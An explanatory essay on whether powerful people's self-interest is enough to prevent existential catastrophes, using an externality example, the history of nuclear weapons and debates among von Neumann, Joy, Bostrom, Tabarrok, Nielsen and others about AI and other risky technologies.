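# Whether Self-Interest Is Enough to Control Existential Risks from Technology, and What the History of Nuclear Weapons Shows

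## The question, and the terms needed to discuss it

A few technologies, of which nuclear weapons are the oldest, could kill a large part of humanity, and perhaps all of it. People who study such technologies disagree about how hard they will be to control, and part of the disagreement is about motives. Presidents, generals and company heads do not want themselves or their children to die. So why would a society run by such people let a technology destroy it?

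The self-interest argument holds that powerful people and groups will control a catastrophic risk because they would suffer from it themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research helped to found modern artificial intelligence (AI), gave a hopeful version of it in remarks reported by MIT Sloan, a business school. "We're all in the same boat with respect to the existential threat," he said, so everyone ought to be able to cooperate. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was much less hopeful in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that AI is "such a glittering prize" that human civilization will find it very difficult to restrain it at all.

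These two statements are compatible. Hinton was talking about what everyone stands to lose together, and Amodei about what each competitor stands to gain. In the same remarks, Hinton called the development of AI inevitable as long as companies and countries compete. The dispute is over whether people will act to avoid the common loss or to pursue their separate gains.

### Extinction and lesser disasters

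An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the second case, people survive but can never recover what they had or might have had. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity but doesn't necessarily cause extinction.

Definitions of existential risk and global catastrophic risk vary. *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the U.S. Code limits existential risk to extinction and uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that would significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited a 2008 book on the subject, set a much lower threshold for a global catastrophe, roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Baum (2009) in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*. The 1918 influenza, which killed tens of millions, easily exceeded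 that threshold but came nowhere near ending the species. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveyed the candidate definitions and found it still not completely clear what counts as an existential catastrophe, including whether to define it by lost potential or lost expected value.

For a discussion of incentives the exact boundary matters less than whether anyone is left to recover. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, expresses the difference with a standard formula of welfare economics:

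W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt, with t running from now to infinity

Here W is total welfare, E denotes the expected value of the sum, c_t is consumption at time t, u(c_t) is the wellbeing people get from it, and ρ is the discount rate on later wellbeing. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A depression or a war lowers c for some years, and then it recovers. Extinction sets S to 0 permanently, which removes every later term from the sum and leaves nobody to learn from the mistake.

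A purely selfish person has little reason to care about most of that extra loss. A contributor to *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, an internet forum thread, wrote that to some people "everyone dying is not much worse than just them dying." An entirely selfish president would dread a war that killed the president and half the population about as much as one that killed everybody. But a president with a deep bunker might expect to survive a global catastrophe that fell short of extinction. The self-interest argument is therefore strongest for extinction and weakens as the number of likely survivors grows, especially if the powerful expect to be among them. A nuclear war might or might not cause extinction, which matters when people use the history of nuclear weapons as evidence about extinction.

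### What "enough incentive" can mean

Someone who says that the powerful have enough incentive to prevent a disaster may mean that the powerful want to avoid it, that they are willing to make the sacrifices needed to avoid it, that they will know of the danger in time, or that they can act together. An invented example shows that some of these can be true while others are false.

Fifty households live around a lake. They drink from it and swim in it, and each has an old septic tank that leaks into it. A new tank costs $10,000. Each leaking tank does $20,000 of harm, spread evenly across the fifty households at $400 each.

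Every household wants a clean lake. When all fifty tanks leak, each household suffers $20,000 of harm, twice the price of a new tank. But a household that replaces its own tank pays $10,000 and spares itself only $400 of harm, while the other $19,600 of benefit goes to its neighbours. So every household keeps its old tank, and each ends up $10,000 worse off than if all fifty had bought new ones. This happens even though none of them is stupid and none has a private lake to use instead.

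Willingness to pay thus depends on what the payment buys. The household would gladly pay $10,000 for a clean lake, but not for a lake that is one-fiftieth cleaner. Owners may also be unwilling to pay when no neighbours are involved. For example, an owner who plans to sell next year, or who has no savings, may not fix a leaking tank beside a lake that they alone own.

Now suppose the lake absorbs the sewage for twenty years without visible change and then turns green in a single summer. Households that would have paid for repairs in the fifth year don't learn of the problem until the twenty-first. For ordinary dangers, long records let people estimate the risk in advance. The annual chance of a house fire is about 1 in 300, according to the Australian Treasury lecture, so insurers can price a policy and towns can decide how many firefighters to hire. Nobody has such a record for disasters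 that would end the species, so estimates of them rely on sparse evidence, models and expert judgement. What people believe about a danger may also depend on what they want to be true. A contributor to *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* recalled that smokers and tobacco company employees were much less likely than others to think smoking very dangerous.

The fifty households could solve their problem if they were able to act together. They could agree that every household must replace its tank or pay a fine of more than $9,600, which is what a household saves by refusing. But someone would have to inspect the tanks and collect the fines, and the households would first have to agree that sewage is doing the damage. Those who doubt it will vote against the fine, so a failure of knowledge leads to a failure of cooperation.

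Economists call the $19,600 an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who decides. The externality exists even though the household drinks the same water as its neighbours, because the household bears only part of the harm it does. Likewise, a person who gambles with eight billion lives, including their own, but considers only their own, ignores nearly all of the potential harm. The Australian Treasury lecture adds the people not yet born, who cannot vote, bargain or sue, and writes the general result as MSB(M) > MPB(M), where M is effort spent on reducing the risk. The benefit to society of a little more effort (MSB) exceeds the benefit to whoever makes it (MPB). At the lake, MSB is $20,000 and MPB is $400.

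A clean lake is also a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, and so tends to be underprovided. The usual example is a lighthouse, which guides even ships whose owners contributed nothing. The forum thread quotes Bostrom, who classed reductions in existential risk as global public goods. One contributor to the thread argued that the shared resource is risky behaviour, because society can accept only so much of it in total and whoever engages in more leaves less room for others. On that view, the problem resembles a shared fishery, where each boat's catch leaves less for the rest. Both comparisons seem right, but for different kinds of protection. Paying for a network that watches for new diseases is like building a lighthouse, and the difficulty is raising the money. Restricting dangerous experiments is like restricting the catch, and the difficulty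 is agreeing on a quota and enforcing it. Some protection fits neither comparison, such as a shelter that protects only a chosen few and that rich people can buy without anybody's cooperation.

One contributor to the thread objected that survival is worth so much to each person that even a selfish one should devote a lot of resources to it, whatever the neighbours do. That would be correct for someone whose contribution decided the outcome. But another contributor replied that nearly everyone's contribution changes the odds so little that a disproportionate effort is a net loss for the individual. This reply is much weaker for a head of government or the head of a leading laboratory, whose choices may change the odds a good deal. The self-interest argument is about those people, so the lake example alone cannot refute it.

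### Whose incentive

So it matters who is deciding. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* describes a week in September 2026 when several kinds of decision-maker spoke publicly about AI development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and two direct competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, said they agreed. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help set a deliberate pace. When reporters asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins".

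All of these people would die in an extinction, but their positions differ. A researcher who thinks the work too dangerous can resign, but that means giving up a job. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to companies that do not, which is presumably why the employees petitioned a government instead of stopping. Amodei had given this reason in January, saying that if one company does not build the technology, "others will do so nearly as fast." An elected official has to answer for burdens that voters notice today, and gets little credit for a disaster that never happens. A state's leaders may fear falling behind a rival more than they fear the technology.

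Humanity as a whole has the most to lose, but it doesn't make decisions as a single body. Humanity's "incentive" is the sum of what every individual would lose, and although that sum is real, nobody makes decisions based on it. Many discussions of the subject go wrong because one person points out that the total loss would be enormous, another points out that a particular company profits from the risk, and each thinks they have refuted the other.

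Who holds the technology also affects how many separate incentives must align. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) wrote in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that a handful of states tightly controlled the development of nuclear weapons, whereas corporations are competing over AI for profit and the United States and China are competing over it for power.

### Nuclear weapons and deterrence

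Nuclear weapons get their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of certain kinds of uranium or plutonium, the nucleus breaks in two, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If enough material is packed together (the critical mass), this chain reaction grows so fast that a few kilograms of metal can destroy a city. Hydrogen bombs also get much of their energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, but need a fission bomb to start the fusion.

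Physicists call a material fissile if it can sustain such a reaction with neutrons of any speed. The two that matter most for weapons, uranium-235 and plutonium-239, are both hard to get. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction. The two are chemically almost identical, so engineers have to separate them by mass, which differs by only about one percent. One method is to pass a uranium gas through thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges that each enrich it slightly. Weapons typically use uranium that is about 90 percent uranium-235. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors produce it from uranium-238, and workers then have to extract it from intensely radioactive fuel. Either route takes large plants, many specialists and usually years of work. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built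 the first bombs during the Second World War, spent most of its money on producing these materials and only a small part on designing the weapon.

This difficulty has made control easier. A government that wants a bomb needs installations that other governments have some chance of noticing, and inspectors can measure and account for the material, which nuclear treaties rely on.

Scarce material limits how many states have nuclear weapons, but it does not stop those states from using them. To prevent their use, governments have relied heavily on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The threat works only if the victim could still strike back, could tell who had attacked, and seems likely enough to carry out the threat. Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which each of two nuclear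 powers could destroy the other even after the other had struck first.

In the terms of the lake, the harm from destroying a foreign city is an externality, because the attacking government bears little of it. Deterrence changes this by making that government expect to lose cities of its own. This makes nuclear weapons a favourable case for the self-interest argument, probably the most favourable there is. But even here, a threat can only influence someone who is choosing whether to attack. It does nothing about a false alarm or an accidental launch, and it has no obvious target when a virus escapes from a laboratory whose staff meant no harm.

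People now ask whether self-interest is enough most often about AI, because many of the people competing to build it believe it could kill everyone. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons has become a common way to think about the problem. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for governing AI from the nuclear domain.

Engineered pathogens are the other main case. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates the Australian Treasury lecture cites, put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at about 1 in 6, with roughly 10 percentage points from AI and 3 from engineered pandemics. These are one person's judgements and could be far off. There is firmer evidence that engineering a pathogen takes less specialised equipment than building a nuclear weapon. Researchers have rebuilt horsepox, a close relative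 of smallpox, from DNA fragments they ordered, for about $100,000 and in roughly six months. That is far from a weapon that could end humanity, but it took no enrichment plant or reactor. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes devastation very likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. Much of the case for it rests on the possibility of a weapon as destructive as a nuclear bomb that requires nothing as scarce as fissile material.

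## Technological pessimism and the replies to it

Technological pessimism is the view that continued technological progress will probably lead to catastrophe unless society changes deeply. The writers most associated with this view were not opposed to technology. John von Neumann worked on the first atomic bombs and some of the first electronic computers, Bill Joy co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, and Nick Bostrom has long hoped for a technologically advanced future. They all accepted that people want to live, but doubted that this would restrain the right people in time.

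### A planet too small for its inventions

*Can We Survive Technology?*, which von Neumann wrote in 1955 while he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, described the world as "both undersized and underorganized". Machines had become much faster since the eighteenth century, but human reaction times and habits had hardly changed. So people mostly used the extra speed to run larger operations over wider areas, and for two centuries there was room to expand. By 1955 there was no room left, because weapons and industry could affect the whole earth.

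Von Neumann expected a ban on the most dangerous inventions to fail. The knowledge that would let a government improve its own climate, for example, would also let it damage someone else's. Officials who tried to separate military science from open science never succeeded for much more than five years. A ban also rewards whoever breaks it, because the cheat gains a weapon that nobody else has. Only a worldwide authority could remove that reward, but countries able to agree on one would already have settled the quarrels that made the weapons dangerous.

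He would have preferred governments to give up war, and here he addressed the self-interest argument, though not by that name. He agreed that the practical reasons for avoiding war were stronger than ever, but people had believed this several times before and had fought anyway. The danger was now real, but he doubted that this would restrain anyone more than a false alarm that people fully believed. This seems right, because leaders act on what they believe. British leaders in the 1930s tried hard to avoid war because they expected bombers to devastate London, but they still went to war in 1939.

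Von Neumann also thought that energy might be free within a few decades and that governments would soon alter the climate on purpose. Those forecasts failed, but his argument about bans doesn't depend on them. He thought humans were good at coming through tests like those posed by technology, "after varying amounts of trouble", and he recommended a long series of small, correct decisions.

Forty-five years later, Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building materials and machines from individual molecules) would lack the obstacles that had kept nuclear weapons in few hands. A nuclear bomb requires rare materials and large facilities. Joy feared that the newer technologies would require only knowledge, and that their products could copy themselves, so the harm from one mistake or malicious act might spread without limit.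 He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Another difference was that governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing these technologies for sale. "There is no profit in publicizing the dangers," Joy wrote. He thought the instinct for self-preservation ought to start a public discussion of them. Individuals clearly have this instinct, he wrote, "yet as a species our behavior seems to be not in our favor."

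Joy proposed relinquishment, meaning giving up some lines of research altogether. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. Officials had concluded that the weapons would take an enormous effort to develop but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. In this case a powerful government restrained itself out of self-interest, because it already had nuclear weapons and a cheap means of mass killing would have helped its weaker enemies more.

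The precedent supports Joy's argument less well than he wanted. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. The United States gave up biological weapons, but no company was selling them. Joy admitted that commercial research would be much harder to inspect than military research, and that companies would resist exposing their trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to report violations "even at high personal cost", which asks individuals to make sacrifices for a benefit that everyone shares.

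### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because nobody knows how to un-invent something. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

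Bostrom's main illustration is a history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines Szilard discovering that anyone could set one off with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could not have warned his colleagues without telling them what to look for. The US government could have closed the physics departments, but the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the reason. Once cities began to explode, governments would have confiscated glass and batteries and perhaps executed people for keeping them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

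Real nuclear bombs are expensive because of the fissile material, not the energy they release. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) put the price of a kiloton's worth of energy, bought as electricity, at about $50,000. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars.

The vulnerable world hypothesis predicts devastation unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Today 15 percent would be about 1.2 billion people. The Second World War killed roughly 3 percent of the people then alive. Bostrom's definition therefore covers global catastrophes in general, only some of which would be existential. He set the threshold below extinction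 because he wanted to know when drastic precautions are justified, and a disaster can justify them without killing everybody.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent nearly every act that almost everyone condemns. Second, countries have no reliable way to solve global cooperation problems when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely for money, power, status or comfort, while a few would destroy civilization even if doing so harmed them greatly. Bostrom calls those few the "apocalyptic residual".

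He regards the hypothesis as an open question and did not try to prove it, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Whose restraint is missing

Bostrom sorted the possible vulnerabilities into types, and in each of them the wish to survive fails in a different place.

The easy bomb belongs to a type of technology that puts destruction within reach of individuals or small groups. If 100 million people could each build a bomb that destroys a city, and only one in 100,000 wanted to, there would be 1,000 bombs. Those thousand people lack an incentive to hold back, since they may want revenge, be deluded, or not mind dying. Threats of punishment wouldn't help much, because the thousand are presumably the people whom such threats fail to deter. Presidents and generals would still want to survive, but they would have to find the thousand in time. With a more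 destructive technology, even one group would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom's example is a germ that could kill billions and that five semi-skilled people could make in a year. He notes that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, both sought biological and nuclear weapons.

In a second type, which he calls "safe first strike", the leaders of powerful states lack a reason to hold back. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could expect some of their weapons to survive a surprise attack, largely because submarines are hard to find. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, one nuclear explosion disables other warheads over a wide area, and nobody can detect a missile launch in time to respond. A leader who badly wanted to live would then have a strong reason to attack, because the side that struck first would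 survive more or less intact and waiting might mean annihilation. Bostrom adds that attacks would be even more tempting if conquest brought large economic gains, as it might if technology made land or raw materials more valuable.

This case is a problem for the self-interest argument because self-interest causes the war. Making the leaders more afraid of death would not help unless attacking became more dangerous than waiting.

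A third type resembles the lake with its fifty septic tanks, but with billions of households. Bostrom imagines a world in which greenhouse gases have a warming effect several times stronger than they really do, putting it on course for 15 or 20 degrees of warming by 2100 instead of about 3. No single driver or factory owner could devastate civilization, and each would bear only a tiny share of the damage from their own emissions, so almost no one would have enough incentive to stop. A national government could tax its own emitters, but its citizens would pay the whole tax and share the benefit with every other country.

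The fourth type is accidental devastation from a technology whose danger nobody has recognized. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would have a yield of about 6 megatons, and at most 8. The yield was 15, because a form of lithium that they had expected to stay inert contributed to the explosion. The blast wrecked much of their equipment, and the fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but if they had been wrong, the test would have killed everyone.

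In a pure case of this type, everyone involved would want to avoid the disaster, and even perfectly coordinated decision-makers would go ahead because, for lack of knowledge, they would think the benefits outweighed the risk. But Bostrom shows how quickly competition can add a motive for taking the risk. Suppose the scientists of 1945 had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to settle the matter. They would have wanted to wait, yet might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. The problem would then resemble the tempting first strike more than an honest mistake.

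Better intentions among the powerful would therefore help most with warming and the race for a first strike, provided that rivals could also trust each other. They would help much less against an individual who wants to kill, and hardly at all against an error that nobody has noticed.

### How society responds

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had alarmed Joy, replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He called the new technologies inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment. Inevitability is a weaker objection than it sounds because, as Bostrom points out, the order in which technologies arrive may matter a great deal even if people will eventually invent everything they can. For example, a vaccine is worth much more if it arrives ten years before a new pathogen than ten years after.

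John Seely Brown, then chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, made a broader criticism in a reply reprinted in 2001. They thought that forecasters of doom assume a technology will keep advancing along its current path and ignore the society around it. Courts, markets, governments, professional bodies and protest movements all change what becomes of an invention. In the 1950s, people expected nuclear power in every home. Genetically modified food looked unstoppable until consumers and governments turned against it. Brown and Duguid thought self-replicating nanotechnology was so far from working that Joy was afraid of something that existed only as a rough idea.

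Joy's critics were right about nanotechnology. He thought a breakthrough to molecular machines able to build almost anything was quite likely within twenty years, but it didn't happen in that time. His expectation that intelligent machines might be possible by 2030 has held up much better.

Brown and Duguid's argument about society is harder to assess, because "society" is made up of people who each need a reason to respond. Shoppers could easily refuse modified food, and politicians could win votes by supporting them. These pressures would not affect someone growing a pathogen in secret, who has no customers to lose. The response to modified crops was also slow. Joy reported that by 2000 more than half of the world's soybeans already contained genes from other organisms. A late correction is good enough for most products, but Joy worried about dangers where doing the right thing only at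 the end might mean losing "the chance to do it at all". Brown and Duguid fairly corrected Joy by showing that technologies rarely develop without control, but they did not show that the control comes before the damage.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thought the warnings themselves do harm. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he complained of a "drumbeat of doom" and asked why anyone who thinks humanity is finished would sacrifice anything to save it. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the world's grim future meant people should look after themselves and those they love. His argument is that fatalism weakens the incentive to make sacrifices for protection, because fatalists don't expect them to make a difference.

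Émile Torres's *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* goes through the chapter passage by passage. Torres answered the charge of spreading fatalism by saying that fear can also motivate people, and that it had led Torres to study the subject. Neither the survey nor Torres's experience shows whether warnings produce more effort or more despair. Nielsen worries that warnings can also attract people who want the power they describe. He thinks early warnings about AI inspired several people who later founded the leading AI companies.

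Pinker also doubted estimates of the probability of extinction. Nobody can rerun history many times and count the disasters, so such an estimate mostly reflects how confident somebody feels. He thought the estimates run too high, because vivid, bad possibilities come to mind easily and because people take prophets of doom more seriously than calm observers. Torres replied that other errors push the estimates down. For instance, nobody is around to observe a world in which humanity has died out, so a long record of survival can make the past look safer than it was. Torres also cited an informal survey by Bostrom's institute at Oxford, in which the experts' median estimate for human extinction before 2100 was 19 percent. The figure shows that the experts don't regard extinction as highly improbable, but it is weak evidence that they are right, since people who study extinction were probably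 more worried than most before they began.

The two also disagreed about the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because many programs stored only the last two digits of the year. The world spent about $100 billion on repairs, and almost nothing happened. Pinker noted that many countries and small businesses had done nothing and had no trouble. Torres cited Pinker's own source, a *New York Times* article that described much of the alarm as overblown but some concerns as legitimate, and credited the repair work with later helping the financial markets to reopen quickly after the attacks of September 2001. Pinker's comparison is good evidence that the most extreme predictions were wrong, but weaker evidence that the repairs were useless, because people who did nothing may have been running software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed.

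Pinker and Torres are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Pinker wrote that "all we know is that very bad things can happen". Torres thought this justified spending modest sums to investigate them.

Some critics accept that technology could cause a disaster but think humanity would recover. The sociologist Steve Fuller, writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, argued that humanity is too weak to annihilate itself and clever enough to recover from its mistakes. He wants governments to plan for recovery, as the strategist Herman Kahn did when he considered how to rebuild after a nuclear war that had killed perhaps 25 to 50 percent of the world's population. Fuller thinks this is politically easier than prevention. He may be right, but the death toll in Kahn's war is well over Bostrom's threshold, so Fuller concedes the vulnerable world hypothesis even though he rejects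 extinction. He also gives no reason why a self-copying organism or a hostile machine would stop after killing half the population.

### How anyone could know

The investor Marc Andreessen, writing for his venture capital firm a16z, compared fears of AI to earlier moral panics and asked what testable hypothesis the people he called doomers could offer. He also suggested that many of them are paid to be alarmed. His firm invests in AI companies, so the same suspicion applies to him.

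Nielsen concedes that nobody can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, since it concerns every technology anyone might ever develop. But the opposite belief, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, has the same defect. It holds, roughly, that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if policing and world government stay as weak as they are. Nielsen held this belief for most of his life without examining it. He thinks many enthusiasts for technology treat it as the default and so never have to argue for it.

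To show that a world can be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could set the planet's surface alight. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry, but the logic doesn't depend on the details. If a disaster needs a deliberate arrangement that nature almost never produces, a past without such a disaster is weak evidence that the arrangement is impossible.

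### Whether the antidote comes in time

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok accepts that the urn may hold black balls but reaches the opposite conclusion from Bostrom's, arguing that technologies change one another's risks. Cheap and fast vaccines would make an engineered germ less dangerous, and settlements on other planets would make the ruin of Earth's atmosphere less serious. So Tabarrok wants progress to be wide, with many people drawing at once, and fast, with little time between draws.

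He illustrates this with an urn that holds one black ball and one white ball, the white one being the antidote to the black. Let a century of human life be worth 1, and suppose that technology adds nothing except survival. If people draw nothing, humanity lives on until some natural disaster ends it after N centuries, which gives a total value of N. If they draw the balls one after the other, there is a 1 in 2 chance that the black ball comes first and everyone dies. Otherwise the white ball comes first, and humanity survives for T centuries, safe from natural disasters as well. The expected value of drawing is

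½ × T + ½ × 0 = T/2,

which is greater than N whenever T is greater than 2N. If a humanity that stopped inventing would last a million years, the gamble pays as long as an advanced one would last more than two million. Tabarrok lets T grow without limit, so drawing always wins in the end. And if people draw both balls at once, the antidote is there from the start and the gamble disappears.

The last step depends heavily on the size of the urn. If the same two balls are in an urn with 98 harmless ones, and people draw ten at a time, the chance that the black ball and its antidote come out together is 9 in 99, or 1 in 11. Otherwise, each is equally likely to come first. Humanity therefore survives with probability 1/11 + ½ × 10/11, or about 55 percent, compared with 50 percent when people draw one ball at a time. Wide progress still helps in this larger urn, as Tabarrok says, but only slightly.

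More dangers make the odds far worse. With ten black balls, each with its own antidote, and one ball per draw, the chance that every antidote comes before its black ball is only 1 in 1,024. Tabarrok's calculation would still favour drawing, even at one chance in a billion, because a tiny fraction of an unlimited future is worth more than any limited one. This result depends on the value of a very long future and does not show that progress is safe. It also gives selfish people little reason to draw, since they would be risking their own lives for later centuries they will not live to see.

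The calculation also assumes that the antidote exists. If the white ball were a pleasant invention with no bearing on the black one, drawing both would mean certain death. Tabarrok defends the assumption by arguing that a civilization with every possible technology would be safe, which implies that something must counter each danger. He also estimates that there is at most one black ball for every 500 million white ones, which leaves plenty of possible antidotes to each danger. But having many useful inventions doesn't guarantee that any of them stops a particular weapon, and the pessimists dispute that a fully developed civilization would be safe. Bostrom thinks there may be no protective technology against nuclear weapons, in which case the world stays vulnerable permanently. Joy thought that a shield against self-copying machines would have to be so powerful that it might attack the living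 world it was meant to protect.

An antidote that exists may also come too late. Tabarrok argues that faster progress shortens the wait between a danger and its remedy. Take a danger with a hazard rate of 2 percent a year, meaning that in each year there is a 2 percent chance of catastrophe if none has happened yet. If the antidote takes twenty years, humanity gets through with a probability of 0.98^20, or about 67 percent. If everything moves twice as fast and the antidote takes ten years, the figure rises to about 82 percent. But faster progress may also spread the dangerous technology faster. If that doubles the hazard rate to 4 percent, the chance of getting through ten years is 0.96^10, or about 66 percent, and the gain is gone. And when a technology destroys everything on first use, there is no wait to shorten. (A separate argument, that richer societies choose to buy more safety, needs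 an economic model of its own.)

Tabarrok's case against slowing down selected technologies is more persuasive. Regulators who cannot tell catastrophic technologies from beneficial ones will also delay some that protect against the catastrophic ones. The people who obey a ban may also not be the ones who pose the danger. If governments banned the use of lasers to enrich uranium, companies that wanted cheap reactor fuel would comply, while a state that wanted bombs might not. How much this matters depends on whether such a state could develop the process alone or would have needed to copy it from those companies.

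### A government strong enough to stop everyone

Bostrom sees limited promise in restricting technology or changing people's motives, which leaves much stronger policing within countries and much stronger global governance. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom judged that the two together "would be sufficient to stabilize most vulnerabilities". He sketched a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that continuously transmits video and sound, software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. He presented this as an extreme measure and did not claim it would be desirable overall.

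Tabarrok objects that such a government would have its own incentives, starting with staying in power. It would want better weapons than anyone who might rebel, and Bostrom himself suggested that a world authority could keep a nuclear arsenal to deter breakaway states. It would need powerful AI with access to most of what people see and hear, connected to armed police. It would favour inventions that tightened its control and suppress those that might enrich a challenger, which could include antidotes. States have also done most of the mass killing in history. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A world state also might not use its power to solve common problems, since existing governments have that power within their own borders and often use it to subsidize fossil fuels instead.

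The last point is serious for Bostrom, because his remedy requires rulers who use enormous power for everyone's benefit. The claim that such a state would seek black balls is less convincing. States have built their most destructive weapons mainly because they feared other states, and a world government would have no equal to fear. It would want weapons that could subdue a rebellious province, and its rulers would have little use for one that might kill them too. The dependence on AI is harder to avoid, since no human police force could watch eight billion people. Tabarrok does accept that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons technology, and he thinks moderate policing of the riskiest technologies might do some good.

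Nielsen looks for an option between mass surveillance and unrestricted technological development. He argues that markets supply too little safety because safety is largely a public good, and he wants it to depend more on self-interest and less on altruism. He suggests, among other things, taxing the harms that a technology imposes on other people, including through some form of "AI danger tax". Such a tax would work on companies that stay solvent and can be made to pay, so it would do little to stop the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

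For that problem Nielsen proposes research into "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with strong guarantees that it would catch catastrophic plots and leave people at least as free as they are now. He does not claim to know how to build one. He takes some encouragement from Apple, which knows more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, because companies like it have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. But Nielsen himself thinks surveillance tends towards monopoly, and people watched by a worldwide system could not switch to another provider as Apple's customers can.

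## The argument that powerful people will protect themselves

Someone who trusts the powerful to prevent a catastrophe for their own sake, as von Neumann, Joy and Bostrom did not, has to believe four things:

1. The powerful would lose by the catastrophe, so they want to prevent it.
2. They will see the danger early enough to act.
3. They can act at a price they are willing to pay.
4. What they do will work.

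Anyone who accepts all four premises can conclude that society needs no special effort to prevent extinction. But the premises can fail separately, so the conclusion is less certain than any one of them. If each has a 90 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.9^4, or about 66 percent. The other 34 percent is the chance that self-interest alone falls short, which is different from the chance of a catastrophe because luck or the efforts of unselfish people might still prevent one.

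### Two versions of the argument

The two clearest statements of this argument are about AI. Both predate the systems that made AI a political issue, so their forecasts are now of historical interest. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, asked whether the world's elites would handle human-level AI well without special efforts. He sketched an "argument for hope" but did not endorse it. He credited its basic structure to the researcher Carl Shulman, who did not necessarily endorse the details.

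According to the sketch, there will probably be visible signs before AI becomes dangerous, because new ideas usually take years of tinkering to pay off and because performance in fields such as vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly. Leaders who see the signs will probably take precautions, as they did against asteroids, because personal and tribal selfishness both favour reducing the risk from AI, though they may not favour dealing with climate change. The precautions will then probably be enough, since leaders can find good experts by simple rules, such as looking for Nobel prizes, and early AI systems can help make later ones safe. The sketch moves from leaders seeing the danger to their acting on it without considering what they would have to give up.

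*Elites and AI* (Muehlhauser 2013) collects other people's opinions on whether elites will manage AI well without help. Muehlhauser's own answer was "probably not". He later ran the US AI policy work of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, which fits that answer.

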